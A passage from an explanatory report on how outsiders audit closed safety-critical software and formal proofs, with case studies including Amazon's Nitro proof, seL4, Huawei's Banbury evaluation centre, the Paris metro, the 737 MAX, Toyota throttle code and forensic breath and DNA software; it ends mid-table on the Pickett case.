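They still have to add the management of PCI devices (hardware such as network and storage cards) and of the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals to the virtual machines. The two statements are consistent only if "all operations" means all the operations verified so far.

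The device code matters because some devices can read and write memory directly. BlueRock's chief executive told Help Net Security that a compromised device driver could use this access to read any part of memory unless the hardware blocks it. That does not mean Amazon's device code is faulty. Mulligan says the company also tests the engine and uses Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs exhaustively up to a size limit. But those methods do not give the mathematical certainty that Amazon advertises.

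Amazon assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and it describes the proof's scope and assumptions in more detail in a white paper. It has also released AutoCorrode, the library it used to build the proof. AutoCorrode includes a formal description of μRust, the restricted version of Rust in which Amazon wrote the engine, and tools for writing specifications and automating proofs. An outsider can use it to check whether Amazon has described the language correctly, but it does not contain the proof of the engine. Even replaying that proof in Isabelle/HOL would not check the whole engine, since Amazon verified the engine's locks separately in two other tools, according to Mulligan.

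Some outsiders have worked with pieces of the project. PLDI, a programming languages conference, offered a 2026 tutorial with two one-hour hands-on sessions, one on reasoning about Rust code and one on proving confidentiality. The exercises used real examples from the engine. This is good training for a future auditor, but the organisers chose the examples.

Amazon has promised wider access twice. In December, Amazon (2025) said it would "engage with customers to provide access" to the implementation so that they could evaluate it and the proofs. In June 2026, Saidi announced a plan to extend access beyond customers to third parties. Amazon gave no date, way to apply or access terms for either promise.

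As of early October 2026, there is no public sign that Amazon has kept either promise. It has not named an inspector or published its terms, and no independent report on the proof has appeared. Someone may have inspected the files under an agreement that keeps even the inspection secret, but that would not help anyone else judge the claim.

*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of Amazon slides that already describes the engine as launched, dismisses claims without assurance as "veneer security". As evidence of independent validation, the slides list three Amazon documents and one outside review, by the security firm NCC Group in 2023. One of the Amazon documents is the engine's white paper, which is "open for public review".

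That review does not cover the proof. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that Amazon hired NCC Group to examine the architecture of the wider Nitro System, and that the firm found no gaps in the design that would undermine Amazon's security claims. Redford and Kuan, who prepared the NCC report, date the work to late 2022 and early 2023, more than two years before Amazon announced the engine.

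Outsiders therefore cannot replay the proof to check that it is valid. They can use the published properties, the white paper and the sample specification to partly judge whether Amazon has proved the right thing, but they cannot search the full specification for omissions like the one in IronFleet. They also cannot check that the proof describes the engine on Amazon's servers, because they have neither the source code nor a way to compare it with the installed program.

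### seL4 before and after 2014

seL4 allows an unusual comparison, because its developers kept the code and proofs closed for five years after they finished the main proof in 2009. In February 2011, Heiser (2011) announced a public release by NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the company Open Kernel Labs. It included the formal specification of the ARM version, compiled kernels for ARM and x86 processors, and a version of Linux that ran on the x86 kernel. The announcement did not list any source code or proof scripts.

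With that release, an outsider could read the ARM specification and decide whether it described a kernel they wanted. They could also test the compiled kernels, but they could not replay the proof or confirm that the ARM kernel came from the code the proof covered. The x86 kernel had no published specification. A customer in 2011 could therefore answer much of the second audit question and very little of the other two.

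In June 2014 the seL4 project announced that it was going open source. In a Hacker News thread about the announcement (wglb, 2014, *Sel4*), one commenter asked why software built with Australian public money was not open already. The code and proofs came out that July. Public funding makes seL4 a weak precedent for a private company that hopes to recover the cost of a proof from sales. But seL4's owners released the code after keeping it closed for years, so publication can come late and still be useful.

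Outsiders could now run the proof scripts themselves, look for skipped steps and trace each theorem back to its assumptions. They could also change a line of the kernel and see which proofs failed. This kind of sabotage test exposed IronFleet's weak specification. The seL4 developers ask readers to trust the proof checker, but anyone who doubts it can now examine the proof with other tools.

Publication lets anyone with the skill and a suitable computer answer the first audit question. It also gives them all the written material they need for the second, although they still have to know what their product requires. To answer the third, a manufacturer can build the kernel from the published source, install it and test whether the hardware meets the proof's assumptions. But if the rest of the product is closed, the manufacturer's customers may have no way to tell which version of seL4 is inside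 it or whether the hardware meets those assumptions.

### Common Criteria evaluations

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, is a compromise between secrecy and disclosure. The developer writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against the security target. A national authority, such as the BSI in Germany or ANSSI in France, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

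The standard has seven assurance levels. From level 4 upwards, the developer must give the laboratory access to the source code of all the product's security functions. Level 6 adds a formal model of the security policy, which is the set of rules the product enforces. Level 7 adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond.

Even level 7 does not require a machine-checked proof about the source code. The developer shows which parts of the code implement which parts of the design, and the evaluators check this by reading. A level 7 certificate can therefore rest on a weaker mathematical claim than the seL4 or Nitro proof. However, the laboratory also tests the product, looks for vulnerabilities and examines how the developer controls versions and delivers the product to customers.

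The laboratory can address all three audit questions, as far as the formal evidence goes. It can check the proofs about the model and the design, compare them with the security target, and test the product. But it is not fully independent, because the developer usually chooses and pays it, and its evaluators follow a published method instead of choosing their own. The authority's review partly makes up for this, because the authority can refuse the certificate.

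The public normally receives the certificate, a certification report and the security target. The developer may remove proprietary details from the security target before it is released. The laboratory's full technical report, the source code and the formal models stay confidential. Customers can use the security target to answer part of the second question, for example by checking whether their installation meets the stated assumptions.

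The certification report also names the version that the laboratory evaluated, so customers can check whether they have the same one. This answers a small part of the third question, and an update can soon make the answer outdated. Customers must trust the laboratory and the authority on the first question. Amazon's customers can read far more about how the Nitro proof works, but no one independent of Amazon has yet reported on the files.

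## How have assessors examined closed safety-critical software?

Common Criteria laboratories routinely read secret code. British nuclear operators, the British government, the Paris metro and the aviation authorities have also arranged for outsiders to examine software that its owner would not publish. None of them needed a court order, unlike the experts who read Toyota's code.

These assessors rarely received a safety proof from the developer. They got some or all of the source code and did their own analysis. Their experience is therefore much more informative about access to code than about access to proof scripts.

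### Smart devices in British nuclear plants

A modern temperature or pressure sensor contains a microprocessor and often tens of thousands of lines of code. The nuclear industry calls such a component a smart device if the user can adjust its settings but can't change what it does. Most manufacturers design these devices for other industries, sell only a few to nuclear plants and keep the code secret.

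The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, leaves it to the plant's operator to justify each device in a safety case. Its inspectors judge it using ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which divides the justification into two parts.

The first is "production excellence", a demonstration that the manufacturer worked well at every stage from the specification to the finished system. The operator looks for recognised standards, a proper quality management system and tests of every function, and has to compensate for any weakness it finds. For example, if the manufacturer cannot produce its design documents, the operator's assessors may work backwards from the source code to show what the program does.

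The operator must also arrange "independent confidence-building measures". A team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, how the supplier produced it and the supplier's tests. ONR expects this team to choose its own methods, which should differ from the supplier's where practicable. The team must examine the version that the supplier will deliver. If the team finds many faults, the operator must go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere, as well as having the faults corrected.

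This is close to an independent audit, although the operator who pays for the work usually wants to install the device. For at least the most critical systems, ONR partly deals with this by expecting a separate group of qualified people to judge whether the measures were adequate.

How much source code analysis ONR expects depends on the system's class. An operator may claim that a class 3 system fails fewer than one in ten times that the plant needs it. For class 1, the claim is fewer than one in 1,000. A design review may be enough for class 3. For class 2, assessors may also trace the order in which instructions run and how data moves through the program. For class 1, they should add formal inspections and look for errors that appear only when the program runs, such as division by zero. ONR wants operators to make reasonable efforts to get the source code for every class.

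### When the manufacturer refuses

ONR's guidance is for its own inspectors and does not oblige a sensor manufacturer to hand over anything. An operator that cannot get the code must show that it made reasonable efforts and had no reasonably practicable alternative. A class 3 device may still be acceptable if the operator does more testing. For class 2, ONR suggests statistical testing, in which the assessors run the device through many randomly chosen but realistic demands.

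If a device fails on one demand in 10,000, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which drops below 1% at about 46,000 tests. An operator who sees 46,000 successes and no failures can therefore be 99% confident that the device fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. About 7,000 successes without a failure would give only 50% confidence.

Those figures hold only if the tests resemble real demands, each test starts with the device in the same state, and the device is set up as it will be in the plant. ONR's example programme for class 1 smart devices includes both statistical testing and source code analysis, so an operator could not easily replace one with the other.

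ONR also limits the reliability an operator may claim after this work. It regards one failure in 10,000 demands as the best justifiable figure for any single computer-based safety system, though it would consider a case for a better one if software engineering advances. The limit applies to the whole system, including the parts that a safety proof takes as given.

### What Adelard learned by asking

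Adelard, a London safety consultancy, asked manufacturers for their code to find out whether assessments like these were feasible. In *Assessment and Qualification of Smart Sensors*, Guerra, Bishop and colleagues (2010) report that they built relationships with several manufacturers and obtained the source code "in most cases". Building each relationship took many months and several meetings. After that, the manufacturers raised fewer difficulties, even when Adelard asked for the code of other devices.

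This result is encouraging, but the researchers do not say how many manufacturers turned them down at the start. Those they dealt with commonly worried about the effort and expense of repeated assessments for such a small market. They generally liked the idea of a package of extra information that the customer would pay for.

The paper also shows how source code helps assessors find faults. One kind of fault that Guerra and colleagues looked for involves interrupts, which make a processor pause its current task to deal with something urgent. Suppose the main program copies the device's error status so that it can add a trivial error. An interrupt then arrives and records a serious safety error. When the main program resumes, it writes back its updated copy, which erases the safety error. A tester would see this only if the interrupt arrived between two particular instructions, but an analyst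 with the source code can list every variable that both the main program and the interrupt routine use.

The researchers discussed any significant finding with the manufacturer before deciding whether it was genuine, because their tools produced false alarms. A hostile relationship would have made this harder. They published their methods without naming the manufacturers or releasing any code.

Adelard later assessed a class 1 temperature transmitter made by Moore Industries for a reactor that Hitachi-GE wanted to build in Britain. *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, by Guerra, Butler and George, describes how the two companies first agreed access to commercially sensitive material. Moore Industries then spent a few weeks answering a questionnaire of around 400 questions, and the assessors visited for three days to go through the answers with the device's developers.

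The assessors used several static analysis tools, which examine a program without running it, and chose tools different from the manufacturer's. They also wrote a mathematical specification for one fairly complicated function and proved that the code met it. They found no problem in that function, and only a limited number of gaps in the production process. This was a trial of the approach, so they did only enough of each analysis to show that it would work and did not complete the assessment.

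Moore Industries had not supplied a proof of that function. Adelard made its own from the source code, and so also chose what to prove. An assessor who does this need not worry that the manufacturer's specification is weak, though the assessor's own specification may be weak too.

### The Sizewell B protection system

British assessors had already done something similar on a much larger scale at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk that started up in 1995. Its computer-based primary protection system shuts the reactor down when readings become dangerous. The American company Westinghouse supplied the system, which has roughly 100,000 lines of code. Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, had independent analysts examine the code with MALPAS, a set of static analysis tools that came out of British defence research.

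MALPAS works out mathematically what each section of a program does to its data. The analysts could then compare the result with a formal specification, which they had to write themselves from Westinghouse's design documents. The work raised many queries, but the published accounts describe no fault that would have stopped the system from shutting down the reactor.

Nuclear Electric also wanted to know that the memory chips in the plant held the program that the analysts had read. In *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (1993), Pavey and Winsborrow describe how they took the machine instructions from the chips, translated them and the source code into the language of MALPAS, and used MALPAS to show that the two did the same thing. Nuclear Electric therefore did not have to trust the compiler to know that the chips matched the source code.

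The safety of the plant does not depend on the software alone. According to ONR, the protection systems together could fail on no more than one demand in ten million. The target was typically one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and one in 10,000 for a separate secondary system. The combined rate is one in ten million only if the two systems fail independently, and the argument for that relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still expects a simple hardware backup where one computer system would not be reliable enough, because it considers the independence of two complex computer systems an open question.

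### Huawei's code in Banbury

In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its engineers read the source code of Huawei equipment in British telephone networks and looked for weaknesses. They reported their findings to the network operators and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

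The government and Huawei both set conditions. Staff had to pass Developed Vetting, the security clearance that members of the intelligence services hold, and new recruits worked under escort until they passed. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, government security teams checked it, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code. Staff could do the core work only inside the building, so the centre produced less during the pandemic.

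Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, so the centre's independence needed protection. From 2014, it had an oversight board chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The board tried to work by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior staff. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters had influenced the centre's spending, hiring or reports. The NCSC reviewed the technical work separately.

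### Why reading Huawei's source code was not enough

The centre's reading of the source code was useful only if it could rebuild the binaries in British networks from that code. A few differences between the rebuilt and installed versions are harmless, such as a date that the compiler inserts. But if nobody can explain a difference, the assessors cannot tell whether the network is running extra code, an older version or code compiled with a different setting.

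The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury examined Huawei's source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's first three annual reports all concluded that the risks to national security had been mitigated, according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*. The third report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), also described two serious problems. Huawei's headquarters had extracted only part of the source code from its archives to send to HCSEC, and Huawei's engineers could not build a product twice and get a consistent binary.

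The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) shows that the board had become less confident. Huawei had by then sent all the source code again, and every new package contained more code than before. The centre and Huawei had looked closely at four products, and after a great deal of work they could build one of them repeatably. The board said it could give only limited assurance until the centre could trace the code it examined to the programs in British networks. The Strategist's *Huawei* said that much of the centre's testing might therefore be irrelevant to the products in use, but it also credited the arrangement with making Huawei's products more secure.

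A year later there was still no such link. No British operator had been able to install the one repeatable product, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks did not have. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* explains why the builds were so hard to repeat. Huawei's engineers compiled programs on machines that still held files from previous builds. Some of their compilers were obsolete, and some could produce different output from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes contained different code. The NCSC and HCSEC decided that Huawei should redesign the whole build process instead of repairing it product by product.

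The centre also found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, it counted 70 complete copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, in four versions. A later version had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating to 2006. The NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than interference by the Chinese state, had caused the defects it described.

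One finding shows why an assessor should examine the binary as well as the source code. Huawei's coding rules required programmers to use safe versions of functions that copy data in memory. The source code contained definitions that gave an unsafe function a name beginning with "SAFE", so a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for the safe one. In the binary for a part of the base station that handled outside traffic, the centre found that about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions.

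The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covered 2019, still gave limited assurance. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in the user-facing code of fixed-line broadband equipment.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes progress in linking Huawei's source code to its binaries. In 2020 the centre received eight product builds whose source code it could easily link to the product in use, with any differences explained. Huawei also promised to provide this link for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. Such a link shows that assessors read the right code, but not that the code is good. Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported during the year, but the board saw no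 overall improvement in the quality of the software.

The HCSEC Oversight Board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC would analyse. It insisted that no contract or negotiation should limit that freedom. If a developer can influence which products are analysed, the assessor is in a weak position even if it can read every line of their code.

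The 2021 report appears to be the last the board published, so the centre's present condition is hard to judge from outside. In November 2020, Huawei moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, because American trade sanctions on Huawei were making the centre's work difficult. Huawei remained the indirect owner. The government had already decided that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and the board expected the centre to receive far fewer new products to evaluate. The centre still had a role in managing the risks of the older equipment.

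Huawei's source code never became public, but the board published its findings in unusual detail. All the board's members, including those from Huawei, had to agree on the annual reports, and the 2018, 2019 and 2021 reports had no confidential annex. Huawei could argue that a detail was commercially sensitive, and the board promised to take this into account as long as it could still report the risks properly.

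### RATP and its signalling suppliers

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has used formal proof on signalling software since the 1980s. The supplier Matra Transport developed the safety-critical software for line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998, with the B method. In this method, programmers refine a mathematical specification into code step by step and prove each step. The software came to about 86,000 lines of Ada code, and Matra had to prove some 27,800 statements.

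Not every supplier works this way, and RATP buys from several. Its engineers therefore developed PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model"), a method that does not depend on how the supplier wrote or checked the software. RATP has applied it to train-control software on several metro lines and to interlockings, which prevent signals and points from being set in dangerous combinations.

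The engineers start from the dangers that the signalling must prevent and write each safety requirement as a precise property, for example that the system never allows two trains into the same section of track. A translator turns the supplier's source code into a mathematical model. The engineers add assumptions about the trains and the track, then use a proof tool to check whether the property holds when the system starts and whether any step can break it.

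The door controller shows why this takes some skill. The tool might start with the doors unlocked and the train moving at 0.95 km/h just after a sensor reading. A tenth of a second later the train could be above 1 km/h, and the property would fail. This situation can never arise, because that reading would already have locked the doors. The engineers have to find the controller's invariant in the code (if the doors are unlocked, the latest reading was zero), prove it and give it to the tool. If they can't rule the situation out, they may have found a real fault for the supplier to correct.

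RATP needs the supplier's source code for this, or the design model if the supplier generates its code from one. It also needs the specifications and descriptions of the interfaces to write sensible properties, and the data for the particular line. RATP could still reach its own conclusion if the supplier kept its proof and every proof script secret, though it would have to repeat much of the work.

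This arrangement depends on RATP being a large customer. It can require access to the code in the contract before it chooses a supplier, and it employs people who can use the tools. A small railway buying a few trains would probably have neither advantage. RATP examines the code closely for its own purposes and has no duty to tell passengers what it finds. Its engineers have published accounts of the method and some of its uses, but the suppliers' code and the complete proofs remain private.

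The proof covers the source code, so RATP still needs assurance that the running program matches it. Some French signalling systems get much of this assurance from a "coded processor". Each piece of data carries a check value, and a separate tool works out in advance from the source code what certain check values should be. If the compiler or hardware introduces an error, the values should stop matching, and the system goes into a safe state. This check runs continuously in service, whereas the comparison at Sizewell B was made once for a particular program.

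### Staged reviews in aviation

Aviation authorities usually see much less of the code. The main standard for software on civil aircraft, DO-178C (2011), sets objectives for the developer's work according to how dangerous a failure would be. Software whose failure could cause a catastrophe belongs to level A and has 71 objectives, 30 of which require independence. Independence means only that someone other than the author checks the work, and that person can be a colleague at the same company.

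The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has traditionally examined such software in four reviews, which cover first the developer's plans, then the requirements, design and code, then the tests, and finally the finished package. Reviewers work mainly by sampling. A reviewer might pick one requirement, follow it into the source code and ask to see the test that covers it.

Under DO-178C, a developer can submit as few as three documents: a plan for certification, an index that identifies the exact software, and a summary of the work done. The developer keeps the code and most other records on its own premises and makes them available to reviewers. This suits a company with trade secrets, but the certification authority must know what to ask for. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal proof, and the same approach to access applies.

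The FAA does not have enough engineers to review everything, so it delegates much of the work. At Boeing, employees examine the company's designs and approve many of them on the FAA's behalf. This solves the problem of confidentiality because employees are already allowed to see the files, but it also means that the company pays the people who review its work.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. In both, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings. The software met its requirements, but the designers had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem.

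The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX. Their report, the *Joint Authorities Technical Review* of October 2019, concluded that the documents submitted to the FAA did not present MCAS, an automated flight control function, as a complete and integrated function. Separate groups received fragments of information about it, and some certification documents were not updated when the design changed. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The reviewers thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have asked for a closer examination if they had known the details.

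The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. It recommended that these employees be able to speak directly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. In 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems and gives the FAA more control over who may act for it.

Reading the source code more thoroughly would probably not have prevented the accidents, since the code matched its requirements. The FAA needed a complete description of the function and the assumptions behind it, and it had the legal power to demand both. Boeing's employees had access to far more than HCSEC's engineers did, yet the FAA, which relied on those employees, understood less about Boeing's product than the British government did about Huawei's.

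### The precedents compared

| Case | Who looked | What they saw | Terms | What they found | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart devices in British nuclear plants | Assessors working for the operator or reactor designer | Design records, staff and, in most of Adelard's cases, source code | Private agreement with the manufacturer; more testing if it refuses the code | Gaps in production records; no fault in the one function Adelard proved in its class 1 trial | Regulator's guidance and papers on methods |
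| Sizewell B | Independent analysts working for the plant's owner | Source code, design documents and the contents of the memory chips | Arranged by the owner as the customer | Many queries, but no published fault that would have prevented a shutdown | Technical papers, without the full code |
| Huawei | Vetted staff of a centre that Huawei owned and the government supervised | Source code, equipment and binaries | Secure building, security clearance, yearly audit of independence | Hundreds of vulnerabilities in one year; no reliable source-to-binary link for most products until at least 2020 | Detailed annual reports up to 2021 |
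| Paris metro | RATP's own engineers | Source code or design model, specifications and line data | Purchase contract | Whether the code meets RATP's own safety properties | Papers on the method and some of its uses |
| Civil aviation in the United States | FAA staff and company employees acting for the FAA | A few submitted documents and samples of the rest | Certification rules; most files stay with the developer | For the 737 MAX, an incomplete picture of MCAS | The 2019 international review |

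## What did experts learn when courts let them inspect secret code?

The assessors in Banbury and at RATP read code with its owner's agreement. In a lawsuit, the reader usually works for the owner's opponents, and a judge decides what they may see. None of the software in the American cases below came with a safety proof, so the experts were looking for faults in ordinary programs. But these cases publicly show what a hostile reader can find in secret software, and which conditions make the inspection harder.

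### Toyota's throttle software

In many Toyotas, software controls how far the throttle opens when the driver presses the accelerator. By 2010 Toyota had recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal could stick, but some drivers blamed the electronics for sudden acceleration. In March 2010, at the request of Congress, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began a study and asked NASA for help.

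According to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*, 30 NASA engineers worked on the study for ten months. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code and ran three static analysis tools on it. They also built models of parts of the software and automatically searched them for sequences of events that could open the throttle.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) found no electronic fault that explained the large throttle openings drivers had reported. It described two hypothetical failures that could open the throttle without leaving a fault code. The first required two separate faults in the pedal sensors, and the second was a software malfunction in the main processor that the car's monitoring system did not detect. The engineers looked for such a malfunction and didn't find one, but they warned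 that this did not prove it could never happen.

Two months after NHTSA released the results, Toyota agreed to show its source code to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The company told the press the evidence would show no defect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011).

The plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software (the kind built into machines). He describes the work in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). From January 2012, he led a team of seven engineers who read the throttle code and related documents in a secure room in Maryland. Guards made sure nobody carried paper in or out. Barr says the team's first reports, in summer 2012, led to a billion-dollar settlement for owners' economic losses. His final report was about 800 pages long.

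Barr presented his findings to a jury in October 2013 in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma state court case. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

A computer's memory stores numbers as bits, and an electrical disturbance or a software error can change one. Barr told the jury that a single changed bit in the operating system's records could stop a program he called Task X. This program calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran several of the checks meant to catch a throttle fault. If it stopped, the throttle could stay open and those checks would not run. The plaintiffs' engineers tested this by stopping Task X in a real Camry.

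### Why the two Toyota reviews disagreed

Barr's team had more than twice as much time as NASA, and Barr testified that it had better information. The team read the code of the monitor chip, which NASA had not seen. The main processor's memory in the 2005 Camry did not automatically correct changed bits, although NASA had believed it did. Toyota had estimated that the software used at most 41% of its stack, a working area of memory that can corrupt neighbouring data if it overflows. Barr calculated a maximum of 94%, without counting functions that call themselves.

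NASA's mistake about the memory was a false assumption about the hardware, like the one about the slow sensor in the door example. Reading the throttle code more closely would not have exposed it.

The reviewers were also answering different questions. NASA was looking for a fault that explained the reported incidents and would not blame the software without finding one, while a civil jury only has to decide what probably happened. The two reviews contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because NASA had left open the possibility of an undetected malfunction in the main processor, and Barr said he had found one.

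Toyota rejected Barr's account. In a federal case that summer, it asked the judge to strike his report, arguing that the plaintiffs were trying to introduce a new theory of the defect too late, according to a National Law Journal article reposted by Benjaminson (2014). The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that Barr was only adding to evidence they had already given.

In Oklahoma, Toyota argued that Bookout pressed the accelerator by mistake and realised too late to stop, according to a summary by Koopman (2014), who also testified for the plaintiffs. Toyota had its own software expert and could cite NASA's conclusion. NHTSA had also examined data recorders from other crashed Toyotas, and most of the usable ones suggested that the driver had braked late or not at all.

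Barr couldn't show that Task X had stopped in Bookout's car, because a failure of that kind leaves no record. The jury also had evidence of about 150 feet of skid marks, which Toyota could not explain, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages, so no appeal court reviewed the software evidence.

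The verdict is weak evidence about what caused that crash, because the jurors heard much more than the software testimony. The inspection is better evidence that a long, well-informed review can find a failure mode that a large, competent team missed.

### New Jersey's breath testers

In New Jersey, a breath test showing a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more can be enough to convict a driver of drunk driving, without any other evidence of intoxication. *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 2008, began when twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger.

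Draeger at first refused to disclose its source code under any circumstances. A retired judge appointed by the court to hear the evidence proposed a standard protective order and invited the company to join the case. Draeger declined. The judge said he could count the refusal as evidence against the machine, but after four months of hearings without the code, he still found the machine scientifically reliable.

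Draeger then joined the case, and in April 2007 the court ordered an inspection by an independent software company. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's remand order in *State v. Chun* gave the company 90 days from receiving the code to report. The two sides couldn't agree on a company, so the court let each choose and pay for its own.

The reviewers disagreed about the code. The defendants' firm, Base One Technologies, said the code fell short of industry standards and that an automatic checker had flagged roughly three possible errors for every five lines. Such checkers flag questionable style as well as real mistakes. Draeger's firm judged the code much more favourably. After ten more days of testimony, the court concluded that the reviews had revealed few actual errors and that most of the other complaints were stylistic or theoretical.

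However, one error was serious, and Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found it. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, and reports the lowest reading. If the results of the first two breaths are too far apart, the driver gives a third, which makes six readings. The program compared them in a part of memory that had room for only four, so it could overlook the fuel cell's reading of the second breath.

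If that reading is 0.079% and the next lowest is 0.081%, the machine should report 0.079%, which is just under the limit. Instead it reports 0.081%, which makes the driver guilty.

The court could correct earlier results because the machine's printout listed all six readings accurately. The court ordered the State to recalculate every result that had been based on three breaths. With a less detailed printout, no one could have told which drivers the error had affected.

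Both reviewers missed another feature, which became known only when Brian Shaffer, the Draeger employee responsible for the code, testified. As a fuel cell ages, it reacts more slowly and gives readings that are too low. If a control test detected this, the program raised the fuel cell's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. With readings of 0.100% and 0.092%, for example, it could raise the lower one to 0.094%.

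The defendants argued that this undermined Draeger's claim of two independent measurements. The court agreed that it undercut the company's marketing but still considered the machine reliable. In tests on solutions of known strength, the machine gave accurate results, and the fuel cell's reading was sometimes the higher of the two. The program therefore could not always be inflating that reading to match the other. The court did order recalibration twice a year instead of once.

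That reasoning is partly sound, because a breath tester can be checked against a known answer. But years of such tests had not revealed the memory error, which appeared only when a driver gave a third breath.

The court also found that the software's tolerance, the permitted difference between readings, was twice what it considered acceptable. In one of the court's examples, the readings were 0.089%, 0.080%, 0.091% and 0.084%. Their average is 0.086%, which gives an acceptable range of 0.081% to 0.091%. The 0.080% reading falls outside that range, so the result could not prove guilt. The mistake was in the machine's specification, and the defendants had challenged it before anyone inspected the source code.

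The court told the State to have these faults corrected and to re-enable a function that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. It also required the software version on each printout and public notice of any future changes to the program.

None of this protected drivers from mistakes outside the code. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered the case of a police sergeant who had skipped a temperature check when calibrating Alcotest machines, which affected more than 20,000 tests. The argument has since moved on to a newer model, the Alcotest 9510. In its *NJSBA Brief in Support of Amicus Motion* (2025), the New Jersey State Bar Association asked to take part in a case about the newer model's reliability.

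### New York's DNA software

When a sample contains DNA from several people, laboratories use software to estimate how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a suspect contributed to it. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed with its probability if a stranger did instead. To do this, it combines results from several loci, which are specific places in the DNA.

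New York City's medical examiner developed one of these programs, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and prosecutors relied on it in thousands of cases. In *United States v. Johnson*, a federal gun case, the office asked to withhold the source code from the defence. Judge Valerie Caproni refused in 2016, and the defence's expert inspected the code under a protective order.

The expert was Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer (not the Adams who proposed proof auditing). He found that FST sometimes left a locus out of the calculation without notifying the user. Part of the code removed a row of data if certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. FST's published descriptions did not include this step.

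Suppose one locus multiplies the likelihood ratio by 100 and another, which favours the suspect, multiplies it by 0.1, giving a combined ratio of 10. If the program drops the second locus, the ratio rises to 100, and the evidence against the suspect looks ten times stronger. Dropping a locus that incriminates the suspect would make the evidence look weaker. Critics said that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

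The laboratory may also have added the function after a validation study, in which case the study tested a different program from the one used in court. The medical examiner later stopped using FST, but Adams's review may not have been the only reason, because the office was also moving to new DNA tests around that time.

### The terms offered in *State v. Pickett*

The FST inspection influenced a New Jersey murder case that depended on results from a rival program, TrueAllele. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. The defence wanted to inspect the program before the judge decided whether its results were reliable enough for a jury.

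*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division, records the negotiations over access to TrueAllele's code in unusual detail. The software's owner, Cybergenetics, was willing to show the code, but the defence considered the terms unworkable. The State later persuaded the company to drop some of them.

| Condition | Cybergenetics' first offer | The State's position on appeal | The defence's proposal |
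|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Chosen by the company | Prosecutor's office | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Supervision | Company representative and constant video recording | Supervised inspection | No specific requirement |
| Notes | By hand, and surrendered to the company | By hand, but kept by the expert | Ordinary notes, extracts of code and screenshots |
| Use of the code | Viewing only, without phones or storage devices | Viewing only, without photographs or copies | Any software the expert needed |
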